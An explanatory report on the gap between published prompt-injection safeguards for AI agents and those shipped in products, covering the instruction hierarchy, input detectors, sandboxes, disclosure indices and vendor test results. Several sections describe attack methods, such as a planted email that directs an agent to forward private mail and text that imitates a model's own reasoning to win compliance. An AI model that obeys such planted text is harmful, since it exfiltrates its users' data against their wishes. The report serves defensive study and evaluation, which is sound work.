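# The gap between published agent safety demonstrations and deployed agent safeguards

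## From a demonstrated safeguard to a shipped one

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and running tools, with limited human involvement. The tools may include a web browser, an email account, a calendar or a computer's command line. Companies sell agents that answer mail, plan trips and write software. These products are useful because they have access to such tools, but anyone who can steer the agent can use that access too. Researchers and vendors have developed safeguards against this risk and described many of them in papers, tutorials and company posts. A safeguard protects people only if it is built into a product, and on the way there it can be weakened, put behind a setting that few people change, or dropped.

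### How an agent works

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, still calls the definition unsettled, but its working description is close to Willison's. The loop separates an agent from a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next message.

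*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives the user's request and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It may then fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It produces a tool call, a request for one action, such as opening a page or sending an email. Software outside the model runs the call. The result goes into the agent's context, the running text that the model reads before each decision, and the cycle starts again.

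The model only produces text, so an agent needs other parts around it. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, names four components: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it operates under), the tools, and the environment, which determines what files, websites and systems the agent can reach. A safeguard can be built into any of them, and a good one in the model may help little if the harness or tools are carelessly designed.

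### An inbox with a planted message

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox. The assistant calls a tool to list the new messages and opens each one, which adds its text to the assistant's context. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions among its ordinary sentences telling the assistant to find private mail and forward it to an outside address. If the assistant treats these instructions as part of its task, it will next call tools to search for the mail and send it, and it may still give the user a good summary.

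This attack is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content an agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating the indirect form in 2023 across applications built on language models. Inbox examples recur in the literature, including one in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) in which the agent shares the user's bank statements. Email is a natural choice because any stranger can send it, but OpenAI also lists calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages as places where a browser agent may encounter planted instructions.

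The attack works because everything the agent reads ends up in one context. Markers separate the user's request from the stranger's message, but as Wang and colleagues explain, the model processes everything as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a command. Engineers solved it by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the same solution is unavailable inside a language model, because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data. They conclude that software around the model has to enforce the separation.

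### Where each safeguard sits

Some protection is in place before the user installs anything. Developers train the model to recognise planted instructions, and some teach it an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail when they conflict. A well-trained assistant would read the stranger's message, perhaps mention it in the summary, and carry on with its task, but training doesn't guarantee this. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, model-level defences shape what an agent tends to do but don't change what it could do.

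An input filter sits between the mail tool and the context, and blocks or flags incoming text that looks like an attack. It is usually a classifier, often a small separate model. Here it would have to pick out the stranger's message from the rest of the inbox. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) expresses doubt about relying on this. The most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the way fraudsters manipulate people, and recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, a request for last month's figures might come from a thief or from the user's manager.

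Another approach is to separate the plan from the data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In one of the paper's designs, plan-then-execute, the assistant fixes its list of tool calls before it opens any mail. If the user asks for a summary of new messages, the list contains only reading them and writing the summary. A stranger's email can still distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends a message. The design is limiting when the user asks for something looser, such as dealing with whatever came in overnight, because the right actions then depend on what the messages say, and a plan written beforehand cannot include them.

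Approval comes later in the loop, when the harness pauses before a sensitive action and asks the user. A user who wanted only a summary would presumably refuse a request to forward private mail. This assumes the user reads the request, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits the files and networks an agent can reach. It offers less protection than one might expect in this example because the assistant needs access to the mail to do its work. It can still keep the planted message from extending the theft to other folders or saved passwords. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that an injection which does little harm inside a tight sandbox could cause exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it,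 when the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

The last defense against the attack is to limit outgoing data. The mail tool might send only to approved recipients, or a check might stop the assistant from opening a web address that contains private information. The attack requires one agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and these limits restrict the third.

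Training and filters make an attack less likely to succeed, but a sufficiently persuasive message may still get past them. A fixed plan, a sandbox boundary or a list of approved recipients enforces a rule that holds however persuasive the message is, provided the rule covers the route the data takes. Safeguards can also be lost in handovers because different parties are responsible for them. A model developer does the training, another company may build the harness, an administrator may configure the sandbox, and the user grants permissions.

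### What "intact" means

A published demonstration is a paper, tutorial, company post or system card (a developer's report on the safety testing of a model or product) that shows a safeguard working under stated conditions. A deployed safeguard is the protection users get from the shipped version of a product in its default settings. A safeguard is intact, whether it is strong or weak, if it ships with the demonstrated design and coverage and is switched on by default.

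Coverage is the easiest part of that definition to overlook. A check on the assistant's mail tool covers forwarding, but if the assistant can also run programs, one of them might connect to the internet without passing the check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight arrangements, from no control to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, can inspect only the requests that pass through it. By the paper's analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement except the one in the kernel. Only four paths were tested, and the outcomes for the others rest on reasoning about the designs. Even so, a vendor may check every tool call, as it says it does, and still leave many of the agent's actions unchecked.

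### Benchmarks, tutorials and defaults

A benchmark runs an agent through a fixed set of tasks and attacks, and usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. This rate lets readers compare defences, but only against the attacks in the set. Narisetty and colleagues point out that readers took such scores as evidence that a defence would resist attackers in general. Other researchers tailored attacks to twelve published defences, most of which had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

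Benchmark tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Existing benchmarks also contain few legitimate instructions in outside text, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction there. A real inbox contains many legitimate ones, such as a colleague's request for an answer by Friday. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that require both replanning and attention to helpful instructions. Almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much useful work. A product team would have good reason to weaken or drop a defence that blocks too much useful work, which may help explain why some safeguards with good benchmark scores do not ship.

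Tests on live products are scarce. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of work on agents that search the web and compile reports, found that 55.9% of the studies used simulated or offline material and 32.4% used the real web. It found no study that tested a commercial deep research product from end to end against planted content. Vendors test their own products, but Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that each company used its own methods and that nobody had independently verified the results.

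Public trials provide useful but limited evidence about safeguards. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes a challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to one person's assistant to try to extract a secret, and none succeeded. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model with one set of instructions. Willison still would not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

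A tutorial or code sample shows that a design can be built and how its parts fit together, but usually doesn't measure how well the design withstands attacks. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, describe their reference servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and leave developers to add safeguards suited to their own use. A company that copies such code gets a working design but still has to do the rest of the security work.

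A product's default settings are what users get if they change nothing, and they can be found through documentation, source code or direct inspection. They don't show how often a safeguard stops an attack, so they are most useful alongside test results for the same system. *R-BED* (2026) uses the term "configured system" for what needs evaluating, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, controls and operating context.

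Configuration can change a safety result considerably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, the software that makes a model part of a larger system. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task among several calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. On one benchmark, that scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. The benchmarks covered properties such as bias and sycophancy, and none involved prompt injection, where the effects may differ in size. Still, the results show that a bare model's score may not describe an agent built on it.

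A product's name also does not identify a fixed configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 observations of the configuration identifier that OpenAI attaches to its responses, across six model names over two months. None of the names, including the dated ones, referred to a stable enough configuration. A changed identifier does not prove that safety changed, but an outsider cannot tell whether last month's test results still apply to today's service.

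### Seven kinds of translation failure

A translation failure is any way in which a demonstrated safeguard fails to arrive intact in a product. There are seven kinds:

- Never shipped: no product contains the demonstrated safeguard.
- Shipped in reduced form: the product has a weaker version of the design, or applies it to fewer actions.
- Shipped but off by default: the safeguard is in the product, but users are protected only if they or an administrator turn it on.
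- Undone by another component: the safeguard does what its designers intended, while another part of the product opens a way around it.
- Worn down in use: the safeguard ships in working order, and users then click through its warnings or switch it off.
- Measured on a different configuration: the published results come from a model, version or set-up other than the one on sale.
- Not treated as a security boundary: the vendor does not accept a failure of the safeguard as a vulnerability that it must fix.

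Several of these problems can affect one safeguard at once. For example, the email assistant's vendor might publish a test in which the user approves every outgoing message, but ship a reduced form that asks for approval only when a message has an attachment. Calendar invitations can also carry text to outsiders, and they need no approval, so the calendar component bypasses the protection that remains. When a researcher reports the problem, the vendor replies that users are responsible for the accounts they connect.

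Outsiders can detect some of these failures much more easily than others. Anyone with an account can look up a default setting. Evidence that a safeguard has weakened in use is mainly in the vendor's own records of what people approve and disable. Outsiders have the most trouble establishing that a safeguard never shipped, because a vendor may run one without documenting it.

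## How many shipped agents document their safeguards

Counting what developers disclose about the safeguards in their shipped agents is the closest available substitute for counting the safeguards themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the public could learn about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Its figures don't measure how well developers protect users, but the researchers asked the same questions about every product.

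### How the researchers built the Index

The team, from Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and several other institutions, found 95 candidates by querying language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue goals that take several steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and either popular or made by a major company. The team excluded tools for a single field, such as GitHub Copilot for programming, but kept Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because people can also use it for general work. The final 30 are 12 chat applications with tools, five browser agents and 13 enterprise agents. Most of the enterprise agents are platforms where a business builds agents to automate its own processes.

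The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as who makes it, which actions need the user's approval and whether outsiders have tested it. They used only public information, including documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. They sometimes opened accounts to look at an interface, but they ran no tests, and they read the documentation for open-source agents but not the code. A second person checked every entry. In December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and allowed about four weeks for corrections. Some 23% of the companies responded, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The Index describes products as of 31 December 2025, so it does not cover later changes.

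### What the 30 agents disclose

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer assessed, the developer's own safety results, outside testing, benchmark results, vulnerability reporting, and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 safety entries across 30 agents. Those 135 are more than half of the 227 entries without public information in the whole Index, although safety accounts for less than a fifth of its fields.

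A blank entry does not always mean a safeguard is missing. The benchmark field is mostly about capability, and an agent may have no known incidents because nothing has gone wrong. The counts for particular safeguards are more useful. The researchers found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents, limits on tool use for eight, and defences against prompt injection for seven. They found no guardrails of any kind for nine agents.

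Developers also document some ways for users to stay in control. Three command-line agents require confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four have no documented way, although they can run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

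Evidence that any of these safeguards work is harder to find. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. They found documented third-party testing for three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 13 agents that operate at the highest levels of autonomy, these four are the only ones with published safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

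The count of four may be too high. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only two dedicated system cards, one for ChatGPT Agent and one for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their entry for Claude Code cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can run on. That card includes tests of tool use, but it covers the model rather than the product that users install.

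### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

The amount of missing information varies by agent type. The Index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the agent acts and the user can only watch.

| Type | Agents | Safety entries with no public information | Usual autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 1 to 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 to 5 |
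| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once running |

Chat agents had the most safety information on average, but the category includes both the highest and lowest counts. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi had information in one each. The browser figure covers only five products, so one vendor's documentation can change it considerably. Still, developers disclosed less about browser agents than about chat agents, even though browser agents usually act with less supervision.

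The researchers found documented sandboxes mainly among command-line tools and browser agents. Enterprise vendors tended to document compliance and data security instead. Seven of the 13 described guardrails that customers could set up but did not describe any sandboxing or containment.

ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, differ widely. ChatGPT Agent works inside a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and its command line has limited network access. It asks the user before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. OpenAI published a system card for it that covers risks including jailbreaks and cyber capabilities. ChatGPT Agent was also the only agent in the Index to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where a request came from.

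Comet, by contrast, works on its own once the user has given it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the agent, no third-party testing and no sandbox. Perplexity had published research on mitigating prompt injection, but it had not documented its methods or results for evaluating Comet's safety. An outsider could therefore read about a demonstrated defence without learning how well the shipped browser resisted attack. During 2025, security researchers reported several injection flaws in Comet. One could make the agent treat text on a hostile page as commands, and another let a crafted link extract data from services the user had connected.

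The paper lists incidents or reported security concerns for Comet and seven other agents: Claude Code, ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise, Manus, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Opera Neon and ServiceNow's agents. (The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press page, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives the total as five, not eight.) Some of these agents are among the best-documented products in the Index, and the incidents are of different kinds. Claude Code's is a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used the agent as a tool, which is little evidence of whether it protects its own users from injection.

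### An undocumented safeguard may exist

Staufer and colleagues use "none found" when they located no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something was absent. Vendors may run safeguards that they don't document, and the researchers had few chances to learn of these because they received substantive comments on only four agents. The nine agents without documented guardrails may therefore still have some.

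A vendor can document a sandbox that has a security flaw or that few people use. Claude Code's entry, for example, lists a sandbox for shell commands that users have to switch on. HubSpot uses a protective layer called PurpleLlama in Breeze and has commissioned a penetration test, but it published neither the test's method nor its results. For platforms where customers build agents, the researchers assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, which may differ from the one most customers run.

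The Index also does not trace safeguards back to the papers and posts that demonstrated them. Seven of the 30 agents have documented injection defences, but these could be weak filters designed by the vendors or the strongest methods in the literature. The figure therefore can't be used as the rate at which demonstrated defences reach products.

### The AIRQ review and its 11%

A larger review, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 3 June 2026), scored 100 agents in ten classes and reported that only 11% were both capable and well defended. Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, leads the project, known as AIRQ, and all three main authors list the company as an affiliation. AIRQ describes itself as independent and vendor-neutral, and its contributors include people from NIST, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents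 pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) also attributed the work to independent researchers. Adversa AI stands to gain if buyers think most agents are poorly defended, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes how a series of AI programs collected public documents and vulnerability records, built a profile of each agent, calculated its scores and checked them. People reviewed the outputs the programs flagged and approved the final set. The assessment did not involve attacking the agents. Each agent's attack surface, meaning how exposed it is to compromise, gets a score from 1 to 10. Its defences get up to three points each for input filtering, isolation, control over actions, output filtering and monitoring, for a maximum of 15.

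The two scores place each agent in one of four groups, with cut-offs at 5 for attack surface and 7 for defences:

| | Defence score below 7 | Defence score 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface 5 or more | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

The 11% is the top right cell. Another 33% of the agents reached the same defence score but were less exposed to attack, so 44% met the review's own standard for adequate defence. It makes little sense to say that the other 89% failed a security bar, because more than a third of them met that standard. Comparing the rows is more informative, since 11 of the 51 highly exposed agents (about 22%) had adequate defence scores, against 33 of the 49 less exposed agents (67%).

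The 11% is also sensitive to the scoring rules in other ways. Several infrastructure tools missed the "capable and well-defended" group only because their attack surface scores fell just short of 5. Published vulnerabilities raise that score, and a severe one in the way an agent runs tools can add as much as 0.6. A well-defended agent at 4.8 could therefore join the group after someone published a severe vulnerability in it, provided its defence score stayed high enough.

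Defence scores depend heavily on disclosure. A control that reviewers can only infer from an agent's architecture earns at most one point of three. An agent with five excellent defences that nobody has documented or examined in public could therefore score no more than 5, below the cut-off of 7. Neelou and colleagues report that public evidence backs only 17% of the defence points they awarded. They present the other 83% as a finding about vendors, but it also shows that much of their own defence scoring rests on thin evidence.

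Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) announced in its headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document". This combines the 11% with an unrelated claim in the review, that one hostile document could compromise almost any agent. The review inferred that claim from the agents' capabilities, since 98% of those it scored combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act. It did not test any agent with such a document.

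The 11% is therefore unreliable as a pass rate, and even less reliable as a measure of how many demonstrated safeguards make it into products. AIRQ does improve on the Index in one respect, because it scores an agent's documented default configuration and gives no credit for protections that a customer has to enable. On that basis, AIRQ concludes that vendors often ship the relevant controls switched off, as options or behind a paywall. That conclusion is more useful than the 11%, though AIRQ's specific claims still need checking. For instance, AIRQ states that no agent in the review ships with an injection classifier on by default, but the Index entry for Claude Code lists classifiers that scan untrusted content.

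### Later counts, and tests of products

A later study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (September 2026), examined the repositories of 157 agent projects. It found conventional software tests in 137 of them and tests related to security or safety in 95. Only eight, about 5%, had tests for prompt injection or similar adversarial attacks. Developers may keep such tests private, so the true share could be higher. If a project has no such tests, an update could break a working defence without the developers noticing.

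*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that some had sandboxes enforced by the operating system and others of similar size had none. Reading the code shows whether a safeguard is present, which documentation alone cannot, but not how well it holds up under attack.

Direct tests of products remain small. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an early test in which 31 of 36 real applications built on language models were vulnerable to injection. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (March 2026) tried several attacks on named coding tools, with mixed results. In a test of whether a malicious tool could obtain private files, Claude Desktop refused to read them and Cline warned the user. Cursor handed over their contents because it didn't check which files the tool could request, and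 the user saw no sign of this. Claude Code gave partial protection in one test and full protection in another, so even a single product can't always be classed as safe or unsafe.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 come closer to testing what users get. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) examines whether security mechanisms protect users of coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. *Harness Matters* (2026) covers six open-source web agent set-ups and two commercial ones, Gemini Computer Use and Claude Computer Use, each in its recommended default configuration. Both address the question the Index leaves open, but each covers only a handful of products, and neither takes a list of published safeguards and checks which ones are in shipped products.

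### What a true transfer rate would need

To calculate the share of demonstrated safeguards that reach products intact, researchers would need a list of safeguards, a list of products and a test of each safeguard in each product. Wang and colleagues' literature search selected 41 papers on defences against prompt injection, which could start the list of safeguards. The search excluded general work on agent safety, so the list would also need other safeguards, including those that companies have described only in posts. Researchers would also have to decide when two papers describe the same safeguard.

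The list of products could consist of the Index's 30 agents and the coding tools it left out. The researchers would have to specify each product's version, subscription plan and settings, and finish testing before the vendor changed them.

Pairing each of the 41 safeguards with each of the 30 products gives 1,230 pairs, but many would be meaningless. An agent that never opens web pages doesn't need a filter for them, and a product with one good filter may not need a second. Even if every safeguard shipped intact in exactly one product, and so reached some users, only 41 of the 1,230 pairs, about 3%, would count as successes. Products could therefore be well protected when few pairs match, so researchers would have to decide in advance which pairs should match.

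For each remaining pair, they would first check whether the product has the safeguard, whether it is on by default and whether it covers the same actions as in the demonstration. They could read the code of an open-source agent, but 23 of the Index's 30 agents are fully closed. For those, they would need the vendor's help or have to infer the design from the agent's behaviour.

They would then attack the product with the safeguard on and off, because if an attack fails against the whole product, they can't tell which part stopped it. The test should also include ordinary tasks, to measure how much useful work the safeguard blocks.

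The attacks also have to reach the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited a representative benchmark and found a defect that discarded 91% of the attack inputs before they reached the agent but still counted them as attempts. An agent with no defences would have looked highly resistant. To rule this out, testers would have to log what entered the agent's context on every trial and count only the attacks that arrived.

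## Training models and filtering inputs against injected instructions

Two safeguards are easier to put into products than the others. A developer can train a model to resist planted instructions, and every product built on that model inherits the training. A developer can also use the servers that already handle incoming content to run a detector, a classifier that scans the content for signs of an attack. Neither safeguard removes tools from the agent or requires the user to do anything. But both only make a successful attack less likely, so their value to a product depends on how often attacks still succeed. Published attack success rates for a single model range from zero to more than 25%.

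### Ranking instructions by source

Markers called role tags divide the text a language model reads into parts: the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the results of tool calls. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to give these parts different levels of authority, a ranking they called the instruction hierarchy. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the system prompt is meant to outrank the user, and that the model may use tool results as information but should never follow instructions in them. An inbox assistant receives a stranger's email as a tool result, so the email ranks below the user's requests.

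The trained model takes in the tagged text and produces more text, which may include a tool call. Training makes the model unlikely to follow a low-ranking instruction, but no separate program checks the ranking while the agent runs. The model's output is also usually partly random, so an attack that fails on one run can succeed on the next.

By 2026 OpenAI was generating attacks for this training automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built only to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing genuine failures, such as successful injections, and rewarded the defending models for resisting the attacks while still finishing the original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and kept GPT-Red in-house.

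Rewarding the defenders for finishing the task matters because a model could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect ordinary capabilities, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model that summer, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a further round of the same approach. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On tests of the instruction hierarchy, in which a user tries to override the system prompt or the developer, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks.

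The training attacks and these tests both came from GPT-Red's methods, so results from outside OpenAI are more informative. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools, tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

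### Models judge the speaker partly by style

An instruction hierarchy can work only if the model tracks where each piece of text came from. Ye and colleagues tested whether models do this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so the probes could learn only what the tags changed inside the model. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning.

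The probe gave the reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when the researchers removed every tag, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. The style of the text determined how the model represented it, and the tags made almost no difference. The researchers also labelled ordinary user messages as tool results, the situation an agent faces when someone plants instructions in a web page. Across four open models, the probes still gave those messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user.

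This confusion can make models comply with harmful requests. Ye and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from a benchmark and added text that imitated the target model's private reasoning and argued for compliance. Six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all ordinary attacks complied about 60% of the time on average. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers had another model rephrase the imitated reasoning to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

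Those figures come from chat conversations in which the user was the attacker, so they don't measure how often email injection succeeds. In a separate experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a private file. Ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts against one model and 0% to 2% against the others. Adding imitated reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

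The researchers also ran 1,000 attempts with the same planted command, changing only the text that presented it. The attempts that the model represented least strongly as the user's words succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 70% for those it represented most strongly that way.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and that developers will therefore have to keep patching models against new ones. OpenAI's results show that patching can work well. An early version of GPT-Red found a similar kind of attack based on fake reasoning, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

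The improvement could mean either that the newer model tracks sources better or that it has learned to distrust one more pattern. The difference matters because an agent that distrusts every request to upload a file will also resist its own user's requests. Ye and colleagues probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models might represent sources more accurately.

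Microsoft's Copilot for Word shows the same kind of mistake in a shipped product. In July 2026 Willison described research by Håkon Måløy in which Copilot could mistake instructions hidden in a source document for part of the user's request. It could then copy them into the document it was helping to write, where they might affect the next person who used that document as a source.

Ye and colleagues also found that the further a passage is from the start of the text, the less the model represents it as part of the system prompt, and that adding more system tags doesn't help. Product teams often put an agent's safety rules in the system prompt, so a rule near the end of a long prompt may affect the agent's behavior less than the team expects.

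### Detectors that read the content first

A detector typically scores each email, web page or tool result for how likely it is to contain an attack, and the product compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the product may block the content, remove the suspicious passage or pass the content on with a warning.

Harmless and hostile content can receive similar scores, so raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items, it would raise about five false alarms a day for an agent that read 500 such items daily. Because the detector is trained on examples, a small change in an attack's wording can also move its score across the threshold.

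According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code uses a probe on the company's servers to check web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to hijack the agent. If something looks suspicious, the system adds a warning to Claude's context before passing on the content. A false alarm therefore does little harm, because the agent gets the content it requested. But when the alarm is correct, the model still receives the attack and has to heed the warning. Microsoft 365 Copilot also shipped with a detector, which failed to catch the 2025 attack known as EchoLeak.

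A detector and a trained model may also miss the same attacks. Ye and colleagues cite research that found models recognise injections by shallow cues such as matching words. If a detector relies on similar cues, an attack with unfamiliar wording can get past both. Two defences that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their failures were unrelated, but 5% if they missed exactly the same attacks. A vendor therefore has to test them together to know how many attacks get past both.

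Ye and colleagues suggest another kind of detector, which would compare a passage's tagged source with the source the model seems to assign it. It would flag, for example, a tool result that the model represents as the user's words. The idea directly targets the model's confusion about sources, but they leave it to future research.

### From a system card to a product

Developers publish many of their injection results in system cards, but the configuration tested can differ from the one in a product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, reports a perfect score for GPT-5.6 Sol against known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. The card covers the model that OpenAI was putting into ChatGPT. Codex and ChatGPT Work continued to run the July version under the same name, so their users could easily mistake the August score for a result about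 their own product. OpenAI also ran the card's safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect most everyday use, so the score does not cover higher settings.

The perfect score was also little evidence of resistance to new attacks. Earlier models had scored between 99.8% and 100% on the same test, and OpenAI retired it in September because recent models' scores were too high to distinguish them.

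Protection against injected instructions can depend heavily on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 3.70% in a browser test with extended thinking and no safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios from the same card, apparently with Anthropic's added safeguards in place. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without those safeguards may see a rate closer to 3.70%.

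In the same browser test, a more capable model wasn't necessarily harder to hijack. With extended thinking and no safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 0.93% of the time, while Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line, failed 29.7% of the time. Extended thinking raised the failure rate of the older Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% but lowered that of Opus 5 from 4.30% to 3.70%. Switching models or changing how long a model thinks can therefore make a product easier to attack.

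Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 partly addresses this problem by stating which configuration each evaluation used. The two names refer to the same trained model with different safeguards, and only Fable is available to the general public.

Some announcements include even less detail. When Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent, in May 2026, Willison looked for an explanation of how it would handle injection. The best passage he found described isolated virtual machines and checks on outgoing data, but gave no figure for how often the model resists an attack.

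A vendor can also improve resistance after a product ships. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks to find and patch weaknesses in the company's browser agent. A published rate for such a product can become too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

### The Trajectory Labs test

A July 2026 test compared two agents that people could install, Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic commissioned it from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which did not share the attacks with Anthropic. The testers ran each of 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model in each mode. An attack succeeded if, outside the test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

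None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09% with permission checks bypassed and no extra safeguards. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 42 times in 720 (5.83%) in Codex's Auto-review mode, where a second model reviews certain commands, and 137 times in 720 (19.03%) in Full Access mode.

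Most of the resistance in Claude Code came from the models. The 0.09% average is two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Auto-review made a larger difference in Codex, where attacks succeeded less than a third as often as in Full Access mode.

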